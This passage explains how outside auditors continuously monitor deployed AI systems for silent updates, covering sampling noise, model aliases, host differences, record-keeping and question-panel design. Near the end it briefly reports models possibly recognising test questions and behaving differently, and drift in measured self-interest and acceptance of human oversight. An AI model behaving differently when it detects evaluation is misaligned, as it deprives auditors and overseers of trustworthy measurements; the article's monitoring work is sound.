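# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems: how repeated outside audits are designed, what they detect and what they miss

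## What is a continuous audit of a deployed AI system?

A continuous audit is a repeated check, from outside, of whether a commercial AI system still behaves as it did before. Auditors may be university groups, regulators, newsrooms or companies that build on the system. They ask it the same questions every hour, day or week, save the answers, and test whether they have changed. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their systems on their own computers and can change them at any time, with or without an announcement. Outsiders cannot see the companies' internal records, so they have to work from the answers.

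The auditor examines the deployed system, which includes the language model and everything else that shapes its answers, such as instructions, filters, web search and memory. A silent update is a change to any of these parts that alters the system's behaviour and is not publicly disclosed by the company. Terminology varies. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, use the term "longitudinal monitoring" and mostly keep the word "audit" for a study at a single point in time, whereas Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, counts continuous checks as one kind of post-deployment audit.

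The auditor writes a fixed set of questions, called a panel, and repeatedly puts all of it to the system. Each round is called a wave. The auditor saves the raw answers along with the time, the model name in the request, the settings and the account. Keeping the raw answers makes it possible to rescore old waves if a scoring rule turns out to be faulty. The auditor then scores each answer so that it can be compared with others, for instance as correct or incorrect, or as a refusal or a reply. The scores are compared with those of a reference sample, usually answers from an earlier period, using a statistical test to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it is, the result is an alarm. Before treating the alarm as a finding, the auditor must read the answers, ask the questions again, and rule out instrument drift, which is a change in the auditor's own tools that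 looks like a change in the system.

A continuous audit can be hard to sustain. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, which ran a set of standard tests on five language models four times a day. The project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Unlike a continuous audit, an evaluation before release tests what a new model is capable of, and the evaluators may work with a version that the public never gets, such as one that does not refuse requests. They also work fast. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their results describe the model as it was during that week. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy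 (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment, once the system interacts with real users, changing data and other software.

A provider can monitor its own traffic, and in some respects it is much better placed than any outsider, because it has the real conversations and knows what it changed and when. But the public learns only what the provider chooses to publish. The mix of questions in real traffic also shifts constantly, so average answers may change in September because students have returned, even if the system has not changed. A fixed panel of questions avoids this problem but covers only those questions.

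### Tokens, temperature and system prompts

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and starts again. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

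pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of this probability at T = 1.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service program with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The three columns below use the same scores and differ only in temperature.

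| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, more than a third of identical requests would lead to something other than an order lookup. Each answer is therefore a random sample, and different answers on two days are only weak evidence that the system has changed. Based on preliminary work, Metaxa and Engler suggest asking each question fifteen to twenty-five times to get a reliable result.

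Before the user's question, the model receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider or developer that the user usually does not see. A new system prompt can change the answers without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. According to Chauvin and colleagues, this happened three times in 2025 to the version of the chatbot Grok that runs on the social network X. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two of the modified prompts on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

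People mostly use a model through a chat interface, such as the ChatGPT website or app. Software uses it through an API, a programming interface that takes requests and returns answers. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider at one API address. Auditors like APIs because they are easy to automate, though the same question may get a different answer through the API than in the app. Each API request includes a model name. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, as the date in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 indicates. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time.

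### Why identical requests get different answers even at temperature 0

The formula above is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. At this setting, software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. The choice involves no randomness, so identical requests should get identical answers, but in practice they often do not.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that a model can answer the same request differently, even at temperature 0. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting to Qwen3-235B, a large model with openly available weights. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

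The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model computes a huge number of such sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its low-level routines order the additions differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the service. Other users' traffic therefore slightly changes the model's scores for possible next tokens, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, the model may produce a different one. Every later token is then based on a different text. When Thinking Machines replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order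 for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Answers to the same request can also vary because servers keep intermediate results from earlier requests and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that batching could not affect the results. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and every logprob in all ten configurations. With reuse on, fresh and reused computation gave different results in 37.4 per cent of multi-step tasks for one small model at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5 per cent when the same model ran in a compressed four-bit format. An outside auditor can neither see nor reset what the server has stored. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces other differences to the number and type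 of graphics processors, with the largest effects in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

The same noise affects the logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw the logprob of each candidate token fluctuate around an average. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found large variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1. An auditor who raised an alarm at every differing character would therefore raise alarms constantly, even when nobody had changed the system, so it makes more sense to compare two distributions of answers.

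### How much the auditor can see

With black-box access, the auditor can only send questions and see the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal values, which are logprobs when the audit is done through an API. White-box access includes the weights. These definitions roughly follow Charnock and colleagues, but usage varies. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having the server logs and system prompts but not the weights, which is the usual position of a firm that deploys someone else's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs and internal documents in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access.

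Logprobs greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In the customer-service example, an auditor who receives them can read the 0.637 probability from a single reply, give or take numerical noise. An auditor who sees only answers must estimate it by counting, and even 100 answers leave a margin of about nine percentage points either way at 95 per cent confidence. Many providers do not offer logprobs, however. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned them on request. Vadlamani and colleagues list independent researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users as black-box auditors; regulators and trusted third parties may get more access, and a company's internal teams can see everything.

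### From housing discrimination to machine-learning APIs

The term "audit", as used for AI systems, comes more from social science than from accounting. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a later variant, researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés under names that suggested different races, and compared the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar tests of internet platforms. Two of their five designs closely resemble what auditors of language models do now: the scraping audit, in which a script sends a platform repeated queries, and the sock puppet audit, in which programs pose as users. They also wanted platforms to be audited routinely and imagined "a kind of algorithm observatory" to do it.

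Those early designs were meant to detect discrimination by a platform, and time played little part in them. *How Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) studied change over time. It tested commercial classification APIs that recognised spoken words, judged whether a review was positive, or read emotions from faces. According to an earlier version of the study, *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), the researchers sent each of twelve datasets to three APIs in spring 2020 and again a year later. Accuracy had moved by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations. Later papers sometimes report this as a third of the APIs, but the unit is an API paired with a dataset. IBM's speech recognition lost seven percentage points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it now often heard "four" as "five". Amazon's sentiment analysis improved on three collections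 of reviews and declined on a fourth. Since the test data had stayed the same, the changes had to come from the services.

Two rounds of testing a year apart cannot show when a service changed during that year, or whether it changed through one large update or several small ones. But the study showed that paid services change while customers are using them, and by amounts an outsider can measure.

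### What an auditor may want to know

Tracking accuracy alone can miss changes in a deployed AI system, because an update can fix some errors and introduce others. *HAPI* (2022), a dataset that follows commercial APIs from 2020 to 2022, includes a Microsoft service that changed 3 per cent of its predictions on a set of faces while its accuracy hardly changed.

Researchers who need to reproduce an experiment care about any change, and so do many developers, whose software may depend on details of the output that no benchmark covers. Chauvin and colleagues use a strict criterion for these users, under which two endpoints are equivalent only if they have the same distribution of answers to every possible prompt. New hardware counts as a change if it systematically shifts the answers. A test of this kind can be very sensitive, but it may flag changes that users wouldn't notice. Chauvin and colleagues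 recommend it as a cheap first check that triggers a closer investigation.

A regulator usually wants something narrower. For example, if an agency has found that a system refuses to help with a certain crime, it needs to know whether that behaviour has changed, but doesn't need to know about a slight shift in word choice. Developers ask the same question about the tasks their product performs. For this kind of audit, the auditor needs questions that test the behaviour and a scoring rule that measures it, and may miss every change in the system's other behaviour.

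Journalists and civil society groups tend to ask what an AI system is telling people, for example about an election. Auditors can answer this without comparing current responses with past ones, but their setup must resemble the user's. Responses to API requests with no system prompt, search or memory may poorly reflect what a voter reads in the app, even if such requests are excellent for detecting changes in the model.

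Metaxa and Engler add a reason for auditing that holds whichever of these an auditor is after, which is that nobody can go back later and question a system as it was. There is no archive to consult, for example, for what ChatGPT told people about voter eligibility last spring. Google's AI-written search summaries disappear when the user closes the page, and where conversations do survive, the provider and the individual user hold them. Even a complete log would contain only the questions people happened to ask. Old snapshots often remain available through an API for as long as the provider keeps them running, but they do not restore the system prompt, filters or search results of a particular week. Metaxa and Engler compare the task with the long-running panels that social scientists use to study education, family finances and the labour market, where researchers collect answers year after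 year before they know which ones will matter.

Metaxa and Engler's own project, AI Watchman, asks language models about hundreds of social and political topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, it recorded a rise in the share of abortion-related prompts that OpenAI's GPT-5 refused. A week later the rate was back to normal. Metaxa and Engler call such results preliminary and do not claim to know the cause. A rise this short appears in very few weekly measurements and could be noise. But an annual audit would almost certainly have missed it, and anyone investigating it now has only the answers stored that month.

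## What do version names reveal about the system being served?

To interpret a stored answer, an auditor has to know which system produced it. The API response usually repeats the model name, but that name identifies at most one part of the deployed system, and the provider can often replace that part without changing the name.

### What can change while the name stays the same

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a deployed system into three layers. The model layer is the weights. A provider can change these by training the model further, substituting a model trained to imitate it, or quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. The system layer is everything the provider adds around the model, including the system prompt, the classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, web search and other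 retrieval, the tools the model can call, the routing that picks a model for each request, and the reasoning budget, which limits how long a model works on a problem before answering. The surface layer is how people reach the system. The API and the chat interface may run different versions of what the provider calls the same model, and a provider may swap the model in the middle of a conversation.

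A version name can identify a model's weights, but it doesn't specify most of the rest of the system. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID stay the same, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It expects the effects to be occasional and minor. It advises customers who notice different behaviour under a previously stable ID to suspect such an infrastructure update first.

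OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT list several changes outside the model's weights. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings and, by mistake, at a third called Extended. On 22 January, it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. On 4 February, it restored the thinking time at the Extended setting. Users saw the same two model names throughout. An auditor who tested the Extended setting every week on hard mathematics problems might have recorded a decline in January and a recovery in February, even if the weights never changed.

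The same can happen in the API. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 25 September 2026 the company fixed a fault in how it encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them. It kept the names gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna but advised developers whose software sends images to rerun their evaluations.

OpenAI disclosed all of these changes, so they do not meet Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update, which requires that no disclosure link the change to a named version and a date. But someone with only the model's name and answers could not have told a disclosed change from a silent one.

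### Aliases and snapshots

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offered its main chat model under the alias deepseek-chat for about two years. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases under that name in the first nineteen months.

| Release date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 42 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 69 |
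| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 96 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 16 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 88 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 150 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 32 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 7 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 63 |

Customers did not have to edit their software for any of these releases, though some of them changed the model a lot. DeepSeek reported that the March 2025 release raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. DeepSeek intended the release of 22 September 2025 partly to stop the model from mixing Chinese and English, and replaced it a week later. A paper that lists its model as "deepseek-chat, September 2025" could therefore refer to any of three models.

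In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias at its new V4-Flash model and announced that it would discontinue the alias in July. The new name, deepseek-v4-flash, contains a version number, as a snapshot's name would, but DeepSeek retrained the model in July and served the result under the same name. In September it retired V4-Flash and began routing requests for it to V4.1-Flash, which has a different architecture. DeepSeek's *Your First API Call* confirms that the API still accepts the old name. This is worse for a continuous audit than an error message, because the auditor's script keeps running on answers from another generation of model.

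The form of a name therefore doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. For example, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates from its model IDs with the 4.6 generation and says it is a common misconception that the dateless IDs move to newer versions. An auditor has to look up each name in the provider's documentation, and may find no snapshot to choose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, lists the undated gpt-6-astra as the only available name.

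Some aliases are useful to auditors because providers redirect them to newer models. OpenAI's chat-latest points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026. An auditor can use it to follow ChatGPT's model through the API, though without the rest of the ChatGPT system. But OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists no dated snapshots for the alias, so the auditor cannot use it to test the previous model after an update. Google Cloud also moves its Gemini aliases to the latest stable model, but it publishes a table of which version each one currently points to.

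An auditor who wants to know what developers get today should query the alias. A snapshot is better for detecting changes in the system layer, because its weights are supposed to stay fixed. Querying both costs twice as much but can help distinguish a change in the system layer from a change of model. If answers from the alias shift while answers from the snapshot do not, the provider has probably pointed the alias at another model.

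A snapshot may also be available from one company but not another. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models* lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 by its full dated name. DeepSeek tells customers to request deepseek-flash, a name it switched to that version on 17 October 2026.

### What developers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall checked how far an outsider can trace such changes from public information. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine developers with their own APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts (companies or services that run models for others) on four further questions.

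| What the developer does | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias means | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
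| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last row has a smaller total because two of the developers have no comparable chatbot. A family name such as GPT-5 did not count, since it does not identify the snapshot that is running. Only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog. The changelogs covered new models and prices much better than changes to existing models. Three or four of the nine developers documented behaviour changes in individual versions; Abraham and Bucknall give both figures.

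GPT-5 shows why a model's name may not be enough to verify which version was tested. OpenAI's system card, a report on the model's safety tests, gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, neither of which is a dated snapshot. Customers can request dated versions through the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not specify in the card which one it tested. So if an auditor measures a refusal rate different from the published one, the model may have changed since the tests, or OpenAI may have tested a different version.

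Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company says it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so Abraham and Bucknall gave only partial credit. Even when a provider names the right snapshot, outsiders have to trust it. The provider sets the model name in an API response, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name match the ones evaluated.

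One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the developers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. This matters most for the middle of the table, where a rater must judge, for instance, whether a page promises a stable version clearly enough. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched the documentation, archived pages and system-card appendices for counterexamples, and a single one would have overturned a zero.

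Total scores ranged from 8 out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with a mean of 16.4. They measure what the public can verify, so a developer with careful internal records could still score badly. Meta's API was also behind a waiting list for part of the study.

### The same model from different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can serve the model, usually under the same name. Closed models are also available through several cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* stated in 2025 that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms. That promise covers the model but not the system around it, which can still differ.

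Abraham and Bucknall found that providers serving the same model can differ in safety filters, precision and retirement dates. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same GPT-5 snapshot may answer a question on one and not on the other. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose which precision it uses. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Such a delay can help an auditor who needs an old model for comparison.

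Measurements suggest that the choice of host can substantially affect how well a model performs. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints that served gpt-oss-120b and found that the highest and lowest scores differed by 4.8 points on a combined quality measure and by 9.5 points on the 2025 AIME. The AIME has only 30 problems, so 9.5 points is about three of them, and chance could produce a gap that large among 19 endpoints if each took the test only once or twice.

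*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) offers better evidence on one possible cause, because the researchers ran the same models themselves and changed only the serving software. Accuracy often differed by several percentage points. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, when it ran on the program Ollama than on the reference software. The share of answers that changed was often larger than the difference in accuracy. The ranking of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons, so a person choosing between models may not notice the effect. An auditor following one model could easily mistake a change of software for a new version.

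Hosts also set their own limits on answer length, image count and tool-call format, so a model may fail a task because the host cut its answer short. *IBIB* (2026), a proposal for testing each route to a model separately, reports no documented case of a benchmark counting a host's limit as a model's failure, but points out that leaderboards do not keep the records that would reveal one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts also differ in speed and in how much text they accept at once.

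*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that some cheap hosts were as accurate as the best endpoint for the same model while others were far less accurate, so price does not show which hosts to avoid. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster.

Few hosts disclose enough to explain such differences. Of the seven in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Together AI stated the precision of each model. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's site for comparing chatbots, tries to avoid heavily compressed models but cannot always see or control what its hosts run. With closed models, it cannot tell whether an answer comes from the model alone or also from routing, tools or later editing. Ferrara (2026) adds in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that companies usually evaluate a model at full precision and rarely repeat the tests on the compressed version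 that most people use.

The host Replicate identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files. Changing even one bit produces a different code. An evaluator who records the hash can later request exactly that version, because Replicate keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host, and they take Replicate's system as proof that the obstacle to better labels is not technical.

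A developer could publish a hash of secret weights, a system prompt or a classifier without revealing the contents. But a customer who receives a hash in an API response still has to trust that the host is running the version it identifies. The hash also does not cover the hardware or other users' traffic, both of which can affect answers.

### What a month of small probes can show

Documentation can show what providers disclose, but not whether their systems change. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reviewed documentation from seven developers and six hosts and also queried live systems. None of the 13 published everything needed to connect a safety evaluation to the system in use. That would include the exact version evaluated, a matching identifier in the API and an explanation of which changes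 lead to a new evaluation.

In four small probes, the researchers also examined answers that steer the user away from a dangerous request without refusing it, compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, tested a single deployment in different languages, and repeated queries over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. They conclude that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and time, but that they cannot cleanly attribute the variation to any particular mechanism.

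Probes of this size can show that a model's name does not determine its behaviour, because one pair of endpoints that share a name but reliably behave differently is enough to establish that. They cannot show how common such differences are. Not every difference comes from an update, either. An unchanged model may well treat the same request differently in two languages, and Thinking Machines showed that server load alone can change answers at temperature 0. Differences over time mean little until the auditor knows how much the answers vary within a single day.

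Finding no change in 30 days is also weak evidence that a name is stable over a year. Going by the release dates above, a 30-day probe of deepseek-chat that began on a random day within those nineteen months would have missed every release about six times in ten. One that began on 1 September 2025 would have caught two.

### What to record with every answer

The requested model name reveals little about the system being served, so an auditor should also save the returned model name, host and region with each query, along with the raw answer, settings, time and account type. The auditor should keep dated copies of the provider's changelogs and documentation in the same archive.

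The requested and returned names can differ for legitimate reasons. Several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can have the API retry it on another model. A request to claude-fable-5 may then return an answer from claude-opus-4-8, with that name in the response. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns of the conversation directly to the fallback model. An auditor who saved only the requested name would attribute these answers to the wrong model. Without a fallback, a declined request comes back as a normal response whose stop reason is "refusal", often with no text. The auditor should save the stop reason too, because otherwise the refusal can look like a blank answer.

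Software can check version names automatically. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), a study of gender bias in AI decisions, used a script that requires every response from a commercial API to name the exact version requested. The UK AI Security Institute's testing program, Inspect, records which model produced each answer. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect's automatic fallback works only on Anthropic's own API and has no effect on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. The same test script could therefore collect refusals from one host and a substitute model's answers from another, which is one reason to record the host. On a gateway such as OpenRouter, the auditor should also choose the host explicitly. *Forty Questions* (2026) did this for 104 endpoints and turned off automatic switching between hosts.

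The record should also include settings the auditor left at their defaults, because providers change those defaults. On 29 May 2026, OpenAI began storing intermediate results from earlier requests for longer, with a new default of 24 hours for most customers. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that reusing such results can alter a model's output, so this may have changed the conditions of audits already running, even if their scripts stayed the same. The record should note which settings are unavailable, so that nobody later assumes a temperature of 0 for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which accepts no custom temperature and returns no logprobs.

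The exact time, preferably in UTC, lets the auditor match answers to changelog entries. Region matters because providers may process requests in different places. Since August 2026, OpenAI has let API customers choose the region for a single request. The account can also affect which model answers. In March 2026, OpenAI began switching paying ChatGPT users to GPT-5.4 mini, a model they could not select from the menu, once they reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company considers "a range of account trust signals" in its work on refining safeguards. Two testers with different accounts may therefore be treated differently when they ask the same question.

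*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends storing each raw answer with the question's identifier, a hash of the prompt exactly as the model received it, and the version of the scoring program. The prompt hash is a simple safeguard against instrument drift. If an update to the auditor's own software adds a space or a line of instructions to the prompt, the hash changes, and the auditor can find the cause without suspecting the provider.

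Changelogs need archiving because providers can edit them. OpenAI's entry of 4 February 2026 on thinking time also describes the reduction of 10 January, but the current page does not show when the company first disclosed it. Only a copy saved in January could show whether users knew at the time. Abraham and Bucknall reconstructed older documentation from Internet Archive copies made one, three, six and twelve months before they scored it. An auditor who saves the relevant pages with every wave will have a much more detailed record and will not depend on the Internet Archive having copied the right page in the right week.

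## How are the questions, repetitions and query times chosen?

An auditor first has to decide whether the panel should estimate what the system tells its users or only detect that the system has changed. The best questions for detecting change, such as Chauvin and colleagues' single letter "x", are those whose answers react most strongly to an update, even if no user would ask them. The questions have to represent the ones people really ask if the aim is to estimate what users are told.

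Survey researchers draw a representative sample from a sampling frame, a list of the whole population. For a chatbot, the frame would be a log of real conversations, which only the provider has, so outside auditors use substitutes. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned twelve models about the US presidential election almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions by hand and took the political issues from surveys of what mattered most to voters.

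A panel rarely covers topics in the same proportions as real use, so the auditor has to weight the results. The estimate is Σ W_h ȳ_h, where W_h is the share of real questions that fall under topic h and ȳ_h is the average score on that topic. Suppose 90 per cent of users' questions concern everyday matters and 10 per cent politics, and the system answers 95 per cent of the first kind correctly and 60 per cent of the second. A panel with equal numbers of both gives an unweighted average of 77.5 per cent, although users get correct answers 91.5 per cent of the time. The weights must also stay the same from wave to wave, or a change in the weights will look like a change in the system. Nearly half of Cen and colleagues' 573 questions called for predictions of election results or exit polls. An unweighted average would largely measure the models' forecasting, which was probably a small part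 of what voters used them for.

The auditor must also decide whether the result should hold only for the questions in the panel or for similar ones too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions asked, from generalized accuracy, which also covers similar ones. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because another equally good set of questions would have given a different score.

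Some changed answers are better evidence of an update than others, so Cen and colleagues separated 158 questions whose answers should not depend on the campaign, such as the date of the election, from 415 whose answers might, such as who would win. They added 32 questions from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. If answers change on all three kinds, the provider has probably updated the whole system. If they change only on the election questions, the cause may be new election safeguards or, for a system that can search the web, fresh news.

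### Topics, languages and ways of asking

An update may affect only part of what a system does, so auditors divide the panel into strata, such as topics, languages and kinds of user, and examine each stratum as well as the total. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained small open models on harmful medical advice to test whether a fixed set of questions would detect the effect. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the scores for self-interest and for acceptance of human oversight clearly changed, but the overall score did not.

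Translation can make a question harder or easier, for instance by removing an ambiguity that misleads models in English. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests for differential item functioning, where a question is harder or easier in one language than the model's overall performance in that language would predict. An auditor avoids most of this problem by comparing German answers only with earlier German answers to the same translation.

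To see how answers depend on the user, Cen and colleagues asked each election question in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". All the models' answers changed to some degree when the question included personal information. The additions turned 573 questions into 12,606 queries and multiplied the cost accordingly.

Paraphrases guard against results that depend on one wording. *GYROval* (2026) cites PromptEval, an earlier project that tried 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Within a subject, scores from the best and worst templates differed by about ten percentage points on average. An auditor who improves the wording halfway through an audit can therefore shift the score by several points even if the system hasn't changed.

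Paraphrases of a question do not count as independent evidence. Kaplan writes most questions in six versions but treats the question as the unit of analysis, because answers to the six versions tend to agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that treating related versions as independent can understate the uncertainty in a score. The test MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Counting all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) of 0.86 points. Accounting for the grouping of versions by problem nearly doubled it, to 1.62.

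Some changes may appear only in longer conversations. Kaplan describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues questioned ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such conversations are hard to repeat because a user's second message normally depends on the system's first reply. The auditor can send the same user messages whatever the system answers, but the exchange may become unnatural. The auditor can also supply the whole earlier conversation, including invented replies, and test only the last answer. This keeps the input identical in every wave but doesn't show where the system would have led the conversation.

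### Questions that are too easy or too hard

A question can show both improvement and decline only if the system answers it correctly some of the time but not always. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a question only if at least one model in its reference group answers it successfully between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, because other questions add almost nothing to the measurement.

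This rule suits a test that ranks models, but an audit also needs some questions at the extremes. If a system has refused a dangerous request in every wave so far, repeating it cannot reveal a stricter policy, but even one compliant answer deserves attention. Scores near the extremes are also less noisy. A yes-or-no score with average p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent and less than 0.05 at 95 per cent. Kaplan's 30 questions on self-interest could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95 per cent of the time, but the shift had to be about 6.5 to 11 points in models that gave it 63 to 85 per cent of the time.

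### Fixed, rotating and mixed panels

A fixed panel of questions gives the cleanest comparison between waves. *Changing Tunes*, a study of political drift, used the same 200 questions for 36 weeks. But events can make fixed questions out of date. Cen and colleagues had written their questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump before Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Two days later they added Kamala Harris, and they kept the Biden questions so that the series would continue unbroken.

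Questions also become too easy as models improve. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, was designed so that the models available in August 2026 would score between 46.9 and 74.6 per cent. Seven weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on its leaderboard scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6 per cent.

If old questions leak into training data, a system may answer them better without having improved at anything else. *GIM* (2026), a test of reasoning across several fields, plans to retire any public question that models have memorised and to recalibrate the rest. NIST tries to prevent leaks in its evaluation programme of July 2026 by keeping the questions from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. An outside auditor cannot fully copy this, because the auditor must send the questions to the provider in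 every wave. A model may also recognise familiar questions as a test and behave differently. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than the others, but could not rule out this effect.

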